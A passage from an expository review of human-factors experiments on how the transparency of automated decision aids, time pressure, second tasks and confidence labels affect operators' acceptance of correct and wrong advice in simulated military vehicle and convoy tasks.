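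The source of the agent's errors could also matter. In Mercado's experiment, the agent went wrong only when it lacked outside information, so participants could believe everything on the screen and had to compare it with the messages they had received. In the Western Australian vehicle task, the Recommender could leave a storm out of its calculations, which made the display itself misleading. More detail makes a true account easier to compare with other information, but it can also make a false account look well supported. This would explain why Mercado's participants became much better at rejecting wrong advice while the Western Australian participants barely improved. It would also explain the 2021 result if participants there had to find faults in the agent's own information.

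Reliability is another possible explanation. Mercado's agent was right 62.5% of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier research indicating that people become more likely to rely on automation when its reliability exceeds about 70%. An operator whose agent is wrong on three missions out of eight has good reason to use additional information to check the agent, while an operator with a more reliable agent may treat the same information as reassurance.

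However, one experiment that Gegoff and colleagues describe counts against a simple version of this explanation. Participants worked with a simulated swarm of vehicles and an aid that was right either 70% or 90% of the time. With the more reliable aid, they accepted more advice without verifying it and accepted more wrong advice. But transparency made decisions more accurate with either aid, and the researchers found no sign that reliability affected this benefit. If reliability alone determined whether transparency helps or harms, the benefit should have been smaller with the 90% aid. Both aids were more reliable than Mercado's, though, so the experiment did not test the full range of reliability.

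Of these explanations, the source of the errors best explains why Mercado's results differ from the Western Australian ones, while reduced checking fits the 2021 result more directly. Both explanations could be true. An operator who stops looking beyond the display will miss both conflicts with outside information and mistakes in the display itself. A well-placed statement of uncertainty can prompt a second look more easily when there is a conflict with outside information, because when the display is mistaken, the agent has no record of having left anything out.

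### Rerouting a convoy

The convoy experiments in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) show that even a very short addition to an explanation can matter. Participants guided a crewed ground vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft through a simulated environment. An agent named RoboLeader recommended route changes, which participants could accept or reject. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats, answer radio requests for information from command and ignore messages meant for other units.

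RoboLeader's messages came in three versions, and each participant saw only one. The shortest gave RoboLeader's recommendation to change the convoy's path. The middle version added the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The longest also gave the age of the report the recommendation depended on, such as one hour. The experiment did not include projected outcomes, such as how much time the convoy would save on the other road.

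Wright and colleagues wanted to know whether reasons would prevent complacency, by which they meant relying on the agent without enough scrutiny. Their main measure was the number of wrong recommendations that a participant accepted. They also timed decisions when RoboLeader was wrong, comparing errors that participants caught with errors they missed. They measured workload with NASA-TLX and eye tracking, and tested situation awareness and threat detection. These measures can help distinguish a participant who trusts the agent too readily from one who is too busy to check.

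In the first experiment, participants had information about the convoy's current route but not about the alternative. Those who received the reason for a change accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who received only the recommendation. Participants who also learned the age of the report lost most of this advantage. According to Bhaskara's account, they accepted significantly more wrong recommendations than the group that received the reason without the report's age, and not significantly fewer than the group that received no reason. Their average was still slightly better than the no-reason group's, so they may have kept a small part of the benefit.

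The three groups did not differ in how often they rejected correct recommendations, so the reasons reduced misuse without increasing disuse. If the reasons had made participants generally suspicious of the agent, participants would have rejected more correct recommendations too. When Wright and colleagues combined decisions on correct and wrong recommendations into a single score, the middle message had only a marginal advantage over the shortest one, so a designer who looked only at that score would have missed most of the effect on complacency.

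Wright and colleagues blame ambiguity, which is more convincing than Bhaskara's suggestion that too much information may have left participants out of touch with the task. The longest message ran to about 15 words, only five or so more than the middle one, and it is hard to believe that so small a difference overloaded anyone. The age of a report, however, was hard to interpret. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or may still be there, and RoboLeader's messages did not indicate how far the age reduced confidence in the report. Participants had to judge this themselves, and some who could not may have left the decision to the agent.

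This would also help to explain why showing the age of a report did harm, while Mercado's statements of uncertainty helped. A warning that fog may affect speed states the consequence, so the operator knows what to check. "One hour old" also describes a limit of the agent's knowledge, but the operator has to work out how it affects the decision. For an operator in a hurry, this difference probably matters more than the number of words.

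Participants' opinions of the messages were a poor guide to how well the messages worked. Those with the middle version made the fewest wrong acceptances but gave the lowest usability ratings. They also trusted RoboLeader least on average. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups overall, although the group with the longest message trusted RoboLeader significantly more than the group with the middle one. Giving people a reason that lets them see an agent's mistakes may well make them like the agent less. Global NASA-TLX scores did not differ between the versions.

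Decision times in the first experiment, measured from acknowledging the alert to choosing a route, also did not differ between the versions. As in the IMPACT studies, Wright and colleagues varied what participants knew but not how long they had to decide. Participants' other duties kept them busy but were the same for all three groups, so the experiment cannot show whether reasons become more or less useful as an operator gets busier.

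In the second experiment, participants had information about the suggested route as well as the current one. RoboLeader's reasons now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The researchers measured several of these, including spatial ability, working memory and a general readiness to be complacent about automation. Perhaps participants who can see hazards on both routes can judge a recommendation without the agent's explanation, so how well they judge it depends on their own abilities.

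The additional information about the routes also seemed to offer some protection against the ambiguous message, and Wright and colleagues concluded that it may reduce the harm done by an explanation that does not fit what the operator can see. With the middle version, complacency was about the same in both experiments, so a clear reason worked about as well whether or not participants knew much about the alternative route. A clear reason is therefore attractive when time is short, because comparing hazards on two routes takes effort. The convoy experiments did not test this, because no participant had to decide under a shorter deadline.

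An earlier pair of experiments by Wright and others, published in 2015 and described by Bhaskara, did include projected outcomes. Participants directed a team of soldiers between checkpoints, choosing among three routes to use as few resources as possible. The simplest display showed coloured routes, the middle one added reasons, and the fullest also added a bar graph of how the choice of route would affect resources over the whole mission.

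In the first experiment, the type of display did not affect how much of their resources participants used. The second added a robot with its own fuel and battery to the team. Participants used the most fuel with the simplest display, but they used more with projections than with reasons alone, and battery use did not differ. They also spent longer at each checkpoint with the two fuller displays. The projections should have given participants the information they needed, since they concerned the quantity participants were trying to save. Either participants failed to combine the projections with the rest of the display or they gave them the wrong weight. Neither experiment varied the time allowed, but projections seem unlikely to help operators under time pressure if they did not improve decisions even when participants took longer.

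### Watching a robot

In other Army experiments, the operator only watched. *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018) describes the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that works with an infantry squad. The robot's display used icons for its plans, motives and predicted outcomes, which the researchers intended people to understand "at a glance". One red block next to an icon meant that the robot predicted it would use few resources, and three meant a great many. A half-transparent block meant that it might need more than the solid blocks indicated.

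Bhaskara reports a 2016 study in which Selkowitz and others compared four versions of this display. Whenever the robot met an obstacle, participants answered SAGAT-style questions about its status, its reasoning and the likely outcome. Scores on status were similar across the four groups. Participants who saw projected outcomes answered questions about reasoning better than those shown reasons without projections, and questions about outcomes better than those with either of the simpler displays. Seeing the projected outcomes may have helped participants understand why the robot had acted.

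Participants who also saw uncertainty did not score reliably better than those with simpler displays. Their scores were not reliably worse than those of participants who saw projections without uncertainty either, so the results are too weak to establish Bhaskara's interpretation that too much information can overwhelm people. Trust also rose with projections but did not clearly rise with uncertainty, and workload did not change.

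These participants had no recommendation to judge, and the task paused for every set of questions, so they never had to act on what they knew before a deadline. The benefit of projections for understanding is therefore compatible with their failure to save fuel in the route-planning task. Gegoff and colleagues also mention a study in which participants monitored a team of soldiers with a similar robot that was right either 67% or 100% of the time. Varying the robot's transparency had no detectable effect, and the researchers found only that people trusted the more reliable robot more.

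## Twelve seconds or twenty-five: a direct test of time pressure

Unlike the early experimenters, Tatasciore and Loft, at the University of Western Australia, varied the time limit between 25 and 12 seconds. They used a vehicle task that their research group has run in several versions. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how much participants had to do in that time.

### The vehicle task

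Participants choose between two air, land or water vehicles by comparing their scores for travel time, discoverability and fuel use. Lower scores are better, and a table gives the importance of each of these capabilities as a percentage.

With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, participants only need to know which vehicle does better on the capability weighted 80%. Weights of 45%, 45% and 10% make the mission harder, because participants have to compare the vehicles on two capabilities.

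The vehicles' initial scores do not account for conditions along the way. Four yellow symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain, and each shows which capability the condition raises or lowers, and by how much. Only one to three of the symbols lie on a vehicle's route. Participants have to ignore the rest, adjust the scores and then compare the vehicles. In this invented mission, a storm lies on Vehicle 1's route.

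| Invented mission | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time (weight 80%) | 10, plus 6 for the storm = 16 | 13 |
| Discoverability (weight 10%) | 11 | 14 |
| Fuel use (weight 10%) | 9 | 12 |

Before the adjustment, Vehicle 1 scores better on everything. The storm makes it three points slower than Vehicle 2, and travel time carries 80% of the weight, so Vehicle 2 is the right choice.

The Recommender does the same sums before proposing a vehicle as Plan A. With low transparency, participants see this proposal and a table in which the more important capabilities have taller rows. They can see how important the Recommender considered travel time, but not the travel times it calculated. With high transparency, the table also labels one vehicle "better" and the other "poorer" on each capability, and three bar graphs show the adjusted scores. Labels above each bar give the symbols of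 the conditions the Recommender counted and the amounts it added or subtracted.

The Recommender can leave out a condition or get its size wrong, and on some missions it does both. If it leaves out the storm, it proposes Vehicle 1, and the high-transparency graph shows a travel time of 10 with no storm symbol above the bar. If it includes the storm but adds only 2, it still proposes Vehicle 1. This mistake is harder to notice because the symbol is there and only the number is wrong. With low transparency, neither mistake is visible on the screen, so a participant can discover it only by working through the mission and arriving at the other vehicle.

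Some mistakes make no difference to the advice. If the Recommender adds 5 for the storm instead of 6, Vehicle 1's travel time comes to 15 and Vehicle 2 is still the better choice. Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment with 131 students included harmless mistakes like this in a tenth of the missions with correct advice, so that participants could not simply reject Plan A whenever something on the graph looked wrong. A block of 100 missions therefore had seven or eight harmless mistakes and 25 that led to wrong advice. On the missions with a mistake, participants who always rejected Plan A would have been right about three times in four. To do better, they had to work out whether the mistake changed the answer, which takes longer than spotting a missing symbol.

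The same experiment indicates how much the Recommender helped. The participants who saw no confidence information had chosen the right vehicle on 84% of 20 unaided practice missions. Judging from their later hit and correct rejection rates, they were right on about 82% of missions with low transparency and 86.5% with high transparency. Accepting every proposal would have been right on 75%. With low transparency, the Recommender saved participants about two seconds per mission but apparently did not make them more accurate. This comparison is rough because the practice missions were few and came first. Still, it suggests that people with 25 seconds can often do this task alone. With 12 seconds, they need the advice more but have less time to check it.

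### What the shorter limit did

Participants in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment used the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher with 12 seconds than with 25. High transparency improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the effects of the shorter limit on accuracy or workload.

The students who saw no confidence information took an average of about 12 seconds to decide with low transparency and 11 with high, with standard deviations across participants of about three seconds. If participants' averages roughly followed a normal curve, about half of these students averaged more than 12 seconds with low transparency, and about a third did with high transparency. A 12-second limit would therefore have forced many of them to speed up, and on these figures it would have affected more people with the low-transparency display.

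That makes it more surprising that high transparency did not reduce the effect of the shorter time limit. If a display saves more than a second of work, it should help most when people are short of time.

This reasoning assumes that participants could answer as soon as they were ready, as the 131 students could. But Tatasciore and Loft write that their participants decided "after" 25 or 12 seconds. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues later pooled the group's experiments, but left this one out of the comparison of decision times because it had "manipulated decision time". Both phrases suggest that participants viewed the screen for a fixed period and then answered.

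If so, participants in the 25-second condition had more than twice as long as people doing a similar task chose to take. They could finish the sums, look at the map again and reconsider. The 12-second condition was close to the pace people choose when they have advice. The difference in accuracy would then reflect both the benefit of extra time for checking and the harm of hurrying. Operators in real control rooms may not get that benefit, because someone with 25 seconds available may well answer after 11.

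How late answers were scored could also matter. If they counted as errors, as they did for the 131 students, a tight limit could lower accuracy even if people judged the advice just as well, because some would not press a button in time. Missing the deadline on a mission with wrong advice would also lower the correct rejection rate, even though the participant had not accepted the advice.

### Helping under pressure and cancelling its effect

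High transparency could affect the performance loss from the shorter limit in at least three ways. The table below illustrates them with invented percentages, assuming that the shorter limit reduces performance by ten percentage points when transparency is low.

| Invented shares of correct decisions | 25 seconds | 12 seconds | Cost of the shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 82% | 72% | 10 points |
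| High transparency: equal help at both limits | 87% | 77% | 10 points |
| High transparency: cancels the effect of pressure | 82% | 82% | None |
| High transparency: helps mainly when there is time | 91% | 73% | 18 points |

In all three cases, high transparency improves accuracy by an average of five points across the two time limits, so that average alone cannot distinguish them. For an operator with 12 seconds, the gain is five points if transparency helps equally at both limits, ten if it cancels the effect of time pressure, and only one if people need time to use the display.

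To distinguish the cases, researchers test for an interaction. They calculate the cost of the shorter limit with each display and subtract one from the other:

mitigation = (L₂₅ − L₁₂) − (H₂₅ − H₁₂)

L and H are accuracy with low and high transparency, and the subscripts give the time limit. If transparency helps equally at both time limits, the result is 10 − 10 = 0. If it completely cancels the effect of time pressure, the result is 10 − 0 = 10. If operators need time to use the display, the result is 10 − 18 = −8.

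Tatasciore and Loft's conclusion that transparency did not mitigate the harm is evidence that transparency does not cancel the harm completely. It is weaker evidence against partial mitigation, because an interaction is harder to measure than an average. Suppose the gains from transparency at 25 and at 12 seconds have equal and independent margins of error. Averaging the two gains divides that margin by the square root of two. Subtracting one from the other, which gives the estimate of mitigation, multiplies it by the square root of two, so this estimate has twice the margin of error of the average gain. An experiment that can only just detect an average gain of five points can therefore only just detect a mitigation of ten, which in the example is the entire loss from the shorter limit. The experiment could easily miss the effect of a display that recovered three or four of those ten points.

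The right comparison depends on the choice a designer faces. If an incoming missile allows 12 seconds, the designer should compare the two displays at 12 seconds, and any gain is worth having. If an organisation wants to give each operator twice as many vehicles and hopes a better display will make up for the lost time, it should compare high transparency at 12 seconds with low transparency at 25. If the better display helps equally at both time limits, accuracy in the example falls from 82% to 77%, so the display does not make up for the faster pace.

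Time pressure may also have made participants worse at catching errors, while transparency mainly helped them accept correct advice. Tatasciore and colleagues found that transparency in the time-limit experiment helped participants accept correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice, and that participants became more inclined to agree with the Recommender. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that participants detected fewer of the Recommender's errors under the tighter limit.

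In an invented example, a decision aid gives correct advice on 75 missions and wrong advice on 25. With plenty of time, an operator accepts 85% of the correct advice and rejects 72% of the wrong advice. Under time pressure, the operator rejects only 60% of the wrong advice, but a more transparent display raises acceptance of correct advice to 91%. The operator gains four or five correct decisions and loses three, so total accuracy is slightly higher than it was with plenty of time. But the operator now accepts ten wrong recommendations instead of seven, which would leave a crew that might fire on a friendly aircraft worse off.

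### Adding a second task

An operator can also be short of time because something else needs attention. In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?*, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) asked participants to do the vehicle task with and without a second, unautomated task. With the second task, participants used the advice less accurately, made decisions more slowly and had a higher workload.

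When participants had only the vehicle task, more transparency improved accuracy. When they also had the second task, more transparency led to faster decisions, higher trust and a stronger tendency to agree with the Recommender, but no reported gain in accuracy. The researchers interpret this as greater reliance on the Recommender. This result is more discouraging for busy operators than the one under the 12-second limit, where transparency improved accuracy overall.

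Participants with a 12-second deadline can spend all 12 seconds on the advice and gain nothing by finishing early. For people with a second task, checking the advice takes time away from other work, so a display that makes a proposal look well reasoned gives them a reason to accept it and move on. This would explain why transparency made decisions faster with the second task without making them better. However, the two experiments had separate participants and conditions, so the difference between their results is only suggestive. Neither experiment combined a short deadline with a second task, though the Patriot crew of 2003 might have faced both.

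A tendency to agree is not always a fault. If an aid is right on three-quarters of missions, an operator who is unsure does better to accept its advice. Signal detection theory gives the response bias that produces the most correct decisions:

c = −ln(3) / d′

The 3 is the ratio of correct to wrong advice, and the operator should rely less on the aid as sensitivity improves. For the students without confidence information, the best c is about −0.61 with low transparency and −0.50 with high transparency. Their actual averages were −0.23 and −0.40. By this rough measure, they agreed with the Recommender too little, and high transparency brought them closer to the best value.

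The formula treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the best c is zero, and if it does more harm than that, the operator should lean towards rejection. The extra agreement in the second-task experiment may therefore have been sensible for somebody trying to get the most missions right, but it would be dangerous for an operator whose wrong acceptances kill people.

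### Do hurried people use the display less fully?

Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure changes how people process the more transparent display. A participant with 25 seconds might compare every symbol on the graphs with the map. With 12 seconds, the same participant might look for the green borders, see that most favour Plan A and accept it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the results with a second task, that participants did not make the best use of the display to verify the advice.

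Later experiments with the vehicle task give this some indirect support. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) describes one in which participants received no, medium or high transparency. More transparency improved accuracy only among people who were better at controlling their attention, meaning that they could focus on relevant information and ignore distractions. If people need spare attention to benefit from the display, anything that uses up attention should reduce the benefit. But the experiment compared people with different abilities, and a capable person in a hurry may not behave like a less capable person with plenty of time.

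Recommendations also seem to discourage careful reading, even without time pressure. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that participants were worse at judging the accuracy of the displayed information when it came with a recommendation than when they had to choose a vehicle without one.

The explanation also doesn't fit the results well. If hurried people merely used the transparent display less fully, its benefit should have shrunk at 12 seconds, as in the invented case where the display helps mainly when there is time. If the display simply spared them arithmetic, the benefit should have grown. Both effects could have been present and roughly balanced each other, so that the graphs saved hurried participants some arithmetic but they still had too little time to look for omissions.

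A simpler explanation doesn't assume that time pressure changes how people read the graphs. With either display, participants must search the map for conditions that the Recommender may have missed. If 12 seconds is too short to search the map properly, accuracy would fall by a similar amount with both displays, and the graphs would still help with the sums. If this explanation is right, making the search easier, for instance by highlighting every condition on a route, would reduce the harm of a short time limit, while adding detail about the Recommender's sums would do little.

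Accuracy rates alone cannot distinguish between these accounts, but records of where people look could. If hurried participants skip the graphs, a simpler graph might help them. If they study the graphs and skip the map, the designer needs to draw their attention back to the map, and a better graph might make the problem worse. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues recommend tracking eye movements, or hiding parts of the screen until participants uncover them, to learn how people develop strategies for using the information.

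### How far the result extends

The group's experiments have mostly used students with no experience of controlling vehicles. The 131 students were about 20 years old on average, and each had a single two-hour session. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that participants were still improving at the end of their experiments. In one, high transparency raised the hit rate among people doing their last block of missions but not among those doing their first. Reading the graphs evidently takes practice, and people who had practised for months might get more out of them in 12 seconds, or they might equally have learned to trust the Recommender and stopped looking at the graphs.

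The task is also simpler than real work. Participants in the later experiment with 131 students handled one mission at a time and learned after each one whether they and the Recommender had been right. A real operator may find out much later, or never, that a rejected plan would have worked, and so has less chance to learn how much to rely on the aid. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that the task lacks the complexity and multitasking of managing vehicles in the field.

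Two time limits are not enough to show where accuracy begins to fall. It might decline steadily between 25 and 12 seconds, or stay level until about 15 and then drop sharply. They also can't show whether transparency would still help at five seconds, when participants might have no time to read the graphs. How much pressure a time limit creates also depends on the task. In a simulated drone task for Belgian military cadets and officers, Salatino and colleagues used 15 seconds for low time pressure and four seconds for high.

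The high-transparency display added reasons and projected outcomes together. Its condition symbols showed what the Recommender took into account (SAT Level 2), and its adjusted scores showed how each vehicle was expected to perform (Level 3). Tatasciore and Loft therefore could not tell which of the two helped, or whether projected outcomes alone would have been enough for someone with 12 seconds, as Chen and colleagues suggested for urgent decisions.

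In this task, a display with only the proposal and the projected outcomes would keep the bars and the adjusted scores but remove the symbols. Participants would have less to read, and they would lose little when the Recommender was right. But when it failed to account for the storm, the graph would show a travel time of 10 with nothing above the bar, just as it would if there were no storm. To catch the error, a participant would have to notice that the score was the same as on the map and remember that the storm should have changed it.

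## Which information improves decisions

The high-transparency display in the time-limit experiment improved accuracy, but it added several kinds of information at once, and a designer with limited screen space needs to know which to keep. A decision aid for this sort of task can show its recommendation, a comparison of the options, the calculation behind that comparison (including the projected effects of conditions such as weather) and its confidence in the advice. The table gives an example of each for the invented mission from the previous section, in which a storm raises Vehicle 1's travel time from 10 to 16 and Vehicle 2's travel time is 13.

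| Information | Recommender counts the storm | Recommender misses the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 1 |
| Comparison | Travel-time bars of 16 and 13 | Travel-time bars of 10 and 13 |
| Calculation | Storm symbol and +6 above Vehicle 1's bar | Nothing above Vehicle 1's bar |
| Confidence | "Highly confident" | Perhaps "somewhat confident" |

Only the calculation shows where the mistake is, and operators have to compare the graph with the map to see it. A confidence label may make them suspicious, but it doesn't show them where to look.

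SAT levels don't reliably distinguish these pieces of information. In the experiments below, the researchers class the final scores as reasoning (Level 2) and the calculation as projected outcomes (Level 3). The reverse is equally arguable, because the scores predict how each vehicle will perform and the calculation explains the predictions.

### Recommendations with and without supporting information

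In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, the Western Australian group varied the recommendation separately from the other information. Each of 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no additional information, another saw the comparison, and a third saw the comparison and the calculation. The aid recommended the right vehicle on 82.5% of missions, and participants had up to 60 seconds to choose.

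Students chose correctly on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. Their correct decisions were also faster with a recommendation, taking 16.1 seconds compared with 17.4. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct on 82.5% of missions, and the students scored 86% in unaided practice, so the students and the aid together did slightly better than either did alone.

Participants who received both a recommendation and additional information were right on 91% of missions, four or five percentage points more than those who saw a recommendation alone. Additional information brought no detectable gain when there was no recommendation. These results leaned against the researchers' prediction that additional information would help more without a recommendation. That prediction fits some theorists' argument that a ready-made answer weakens people's sense that the decision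 is theirs and gives them less reason to study the evidence.

This is weaker evidence for showing the two together than it may seem. One gain was statistically significant and the other was not, but the difference between them was not significant either (p = 0.28). The information may also help a little without a recommendation. The gain with recommendations is better supported, because the researchers planned that comparison in advance and it agrees with their earlier experiments.

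The bars also come close to being a recommendation themselves. If travel time carries 80% of the weight and one vehicle has the shorter travel-time bar, the display effectively shows which vehicle is better. Removing the formal recommendation therefore removed only part of the advice, which could explain why the two conditions were hard to tell apart.

Participants may have studied the additional information harder when they had no recommendation. After each mission, those given the information had three seconds to say whether it was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny, and the question itself may have prompted more checking than usual, since participants could expect to be asked about the graph after every mission.

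Without recommendations, participants who received additional information took longer to make correct decisions and rated their workload higher than those who used the map alone, and they were no more accurate. A graph without a recommendation therefore seems not worth showing to an operator who has only a few seconds to decide.

### Showing the calculation

Correct decisions took longest with the comparison alone. Averaged over missions with and without recommendations, they took 14.2 seconds with no additional information, 19.9 with the comparison, and 15.7 with both the comparison and the calculation. Workload ratings were also lower with both than with the comparison alone (52.9 versus 59.3 out of 100). Accuracy did not differ reliably between these two displays.

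Adding information to the graph made people faster because it made the bars easier to check. To check a bar without that information, a participant has to find the conditions on the map, redo the sum and compare the result with the bar. If the graph also shows the storm symbol and the +6, the participant only has to match them with the same symbol and number on the map.

The comparison with the no-information group is less fair. Only the other two groups had to judge after each mission whether the display was accurate, and some of their extra time may have gone into preparing for that question. In the research group's experiment with 131 students, participants were not asked this question and decided faster with the fuller display than with the basic one.

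Gegoff and colleagues had earlier tested whether the calculation helps people cope with aids of different reliability. They assigned 193 participants to an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Everyone saw a recommendation and a comparison of the vehicles, and half also saw the calculation. The time limit was again 60 seconds. The researchers counted an aid as unreliable on a mission if any of its information was wrong, even when the recommendation was right, so the aids gave correct advice somewhat more often than 65% and 90% of the time.

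When participants saw only the comparison, they scored fewer hits with the less reliable aid. The gap was roughly ten percentage points, judging from the published averages and test results. It nearly disappeared when they also saw the calculation. People who know that an aid often makes mistakes may reject its good advice as a precaution, and the calculation lets them see when the aid has handled a particular mission correctly.

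A hit in this experiment also required judging the information correctly, so some of the missing hits may have come from people who accepted good advice but overlooked a harmless mistake in it. The less reliable aid could have produced more of these failures just because it made more mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the analysis on 90 missions that were identical for both aids, and found the same or stronger effects. The calculation therefore did help people use the less reliable aid, but the measure cannot separate willingness to accept its advice from skill in spotting its mistakes.

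The calculation did not help people catch the errors of the more reliable (90%) aid. Participants rejected 65% of its wrong advice with the calculation and 67% without it. With the calculation, users of the less reliable aid rejected 76% of its wrong advice. These rates are imprecise because each participant had fewer than 12 chances to reject the more reliable aid's wrong advice. That aid had faulty information on only 12 of the 120 missions, and some of those faults were harmless.

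Decisions took 13.5 seconds on average with the calculation and 18.0 without it, a saving similar to that in the later experiment. Decisions were also about three seconds faster with the more reliable aid. People who expect an aid to be right seem to spend less time looking for reasons to disagree with it.

### When people bother to check

Gegoff and colleagues explain the missed errors with the expected-value account of attention, which grew out of engineers' models of how operators monitor machinery and later computational models of where people look. In a simplified version for automated advice, an operator checks when

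(1 − r) × q × L > C

Here r is how reliable the operator believes the aid is, q is the chance that a check would expose a mistake, L is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and C is the time, effort or money that checking takes.

Suppose that an operator loses 20 points for accepting wrong advice and 3 points for each check, and that a check catches three-quarters of mistakes. If the aid is right 90% of the time, a check saves 0.1 × 0.75 × 20 = 1.5 points on average, so it isn't worth making. If the aid is right 65% of the time, a check saves 5.25 points and is worth making. The operator with the better aid will therefore accept some wrong advice, which is sensible if the figures are right. Operators can decide badly when they misjudge one of these quantities, most obviously when they underestimate the harm that a rare error can do.

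*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) applied similar reasoning to AI systems that explain their answers. A person can accept the answer, do the task alone or check the answer, perhaps using the explanation. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, it gives people no new reason to check, which may be why many experiments had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. An explanation should help when it makes checking easier or when more depends on the answer. The calculation in the vehicle task makes checking easier, but with a 90% reliable aid the expected benefit may still be too small for people to bother.

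*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* comes closest to a direct test, because checking had a visible price. When the researchers increased the amount of bonus lost for a wrong choice, participants paid to use the calculator more often and rejected more wrong advice, as the account predicts for a larger L. They also reported a higher workload.

With the more transparent display, people used the calculator less and no longer spent extra time on high-stakes missions, but their decisions were no more accurate. The display may have given them an easier way to check the aid, or it may have made the aid look more trustworthy, so that people expected to gain less from checking it. The calculator records are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they do not include checks made by eye.

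Higher stakes do not always change behaviour. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues used the same method with 73 students and found no effect on accuracy, decision time, or how often people chose the fuller display when they had a choice. They doubt that the students ignored the stakes, since the method had worked before. But the bonus was at most 30 Australian dollars for 150 missions, or about 20 cents a mission, so the stakes were far lower than the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

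Telling people to be careful seems to do little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants in a vehicle task received feedback whenever their trust was inappropriate, along with an instruction to take their time and check the display carefully. This did not improve their accuracy or increase the benefit of transparency, which again made decisions faster and more accurate. On the expected-value account, the reason may be that an instruction to check doesn't reduce the work of checking, as a better display does. It's also possible that participants followed the instruction but were not good enough at finding the mistakes.

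In this account, time pressure mainly affects C. A four-second check matters little when an operator would otherwise answer after 11 of 25 seconds. If the limit is 12 seconds, the same check may make the answer late, which may count as an error. Hurried operators could therefore stop checking even if they trust the aid no more than before.

### What confidence labels change

A confidence label should help an operator decide which advice to check. In the example above, if advice labelled "somewhat confident" is right 60% of the time and advice labelled "highly confident" is right 90% of the time, a check is worth 6 points for the first and 1.5 for the second. An operator who checks only the "somewhat confident" advice would make checks only where they are worthwhile.

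Tatasciore and colleagues gave such labels to 67 of the 131 students in their 25-second experiment and told them what percentage each label stood for. Each label appeared on half the missions, and the aid's accuracy matched those percentages exactly. The table gives these students' results, averaged over low and high transparency. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
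|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 60% | 90% |
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias, c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| All decisions correct | about 82% | about 88% |

The students clearly used the labels. When the aid was highly confident, they agreed with it more, decided faster and rated their workload lower. But the labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability compared with the group without them. On missions where the aid was highly confident, students with labels made more correct acceptances but fewer correct rejections, and the reverse happened on the other missions.

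The students were no better at telling good advice from bad when the aid was only somewhat confident. The small difference in d′ could easily be due to chance. They took longer over this advice and rejected more of it, both good and bad. If the confidence label had led them to check more effectively, their sensitivity should have risen on those missions, particularly with the high-transparency display, which gave them more information to check the advice against. Tatasciore and colleagues looked for this combined benefit and found none.

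They also underused highly confident advice. Had they accepted all of it, they would have been right on 90% of those missions instead of about 88%. Under the previous section's formula for the best response bias, the ideal c for these missions is about −1.22, which means a much stronger tendency to agree with the advice than the students' actual −0.53. For the somewhat confident missions, the ideal is −0.22, almost exactly the students' actual value. This calculation again treats all errors as equally serious.

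Earlier experiments gave mixed results, which Tatasciore and colleagues attribute partly to how informative the labels were. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence relied on it less blindly than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many rejected all low-confidence advice. This was a good rule because such advice was usually wrong, but it meant they also rejected the advice that was right. The same rule would have hurt the students, because somewhat confident advice was right more than half the time.

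Graded alarms, which separate "potentially too high" from "too high", have also improved decisions compared with simple alarms in experiments where participants had a second task to do at the same time. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people who have little time to verify advice may depend more on a quick cue about its quality. Confidence labels are therefore worth testing under a short time limit, since two words take under a second to read. But they probably won't work if the aid's confidence is misplaced. For example, an aid may be highly confident because it has overlooked a storm.

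### Graphics and text

In the experiments with graphs, the calculation saved people more than four seconds per decision, but the IMPACT researchers found that more information slowed people slightly. Gegoff and colleagues think the format is the likely reason, because their display used icons and bars while other researchers typically used text.

A rough calculation makes this plausible. In the invented mission, the comparison of travel times could read: "The storm adds 6 to Vehicle 1's travel time, making it 16 against 13 for Vehicle 2." At four words a second, that takes just over four seconds to read, and similar sentences for discoverability and fuel would bring the total to about 13 seconds. With two bars of different heights, the reader can almost immediately see which vehicle is faster. The reader can also skip the bars for less important capabilities, but has to start reading a sentence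 to find out that it doesn't matter.

Graphics also have an advantage over text when the operator checks the aid's work. The symbol above the bar matches the one on the map, so a participant can search for the same picture. With text, the participant has to turn the word "storm" into a symbol, find it and then compare the numbers.

Still, none of these experiments presented the same information as both text and graphics, so the claim that graphics are faster rests on comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. In both Gegoff experiments, the slower display was also a graph, so the time saved came from adding the calculation to the bars. Participants were slower with the bars alone than with no additional information, which shows that a graph can slow people down if they have to do the calculation themselves. The two formats would be easy to compare in the vehicle task, because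 it already lists every condition in a text window as well as on the map.

### Which results might not survive a shorter limit

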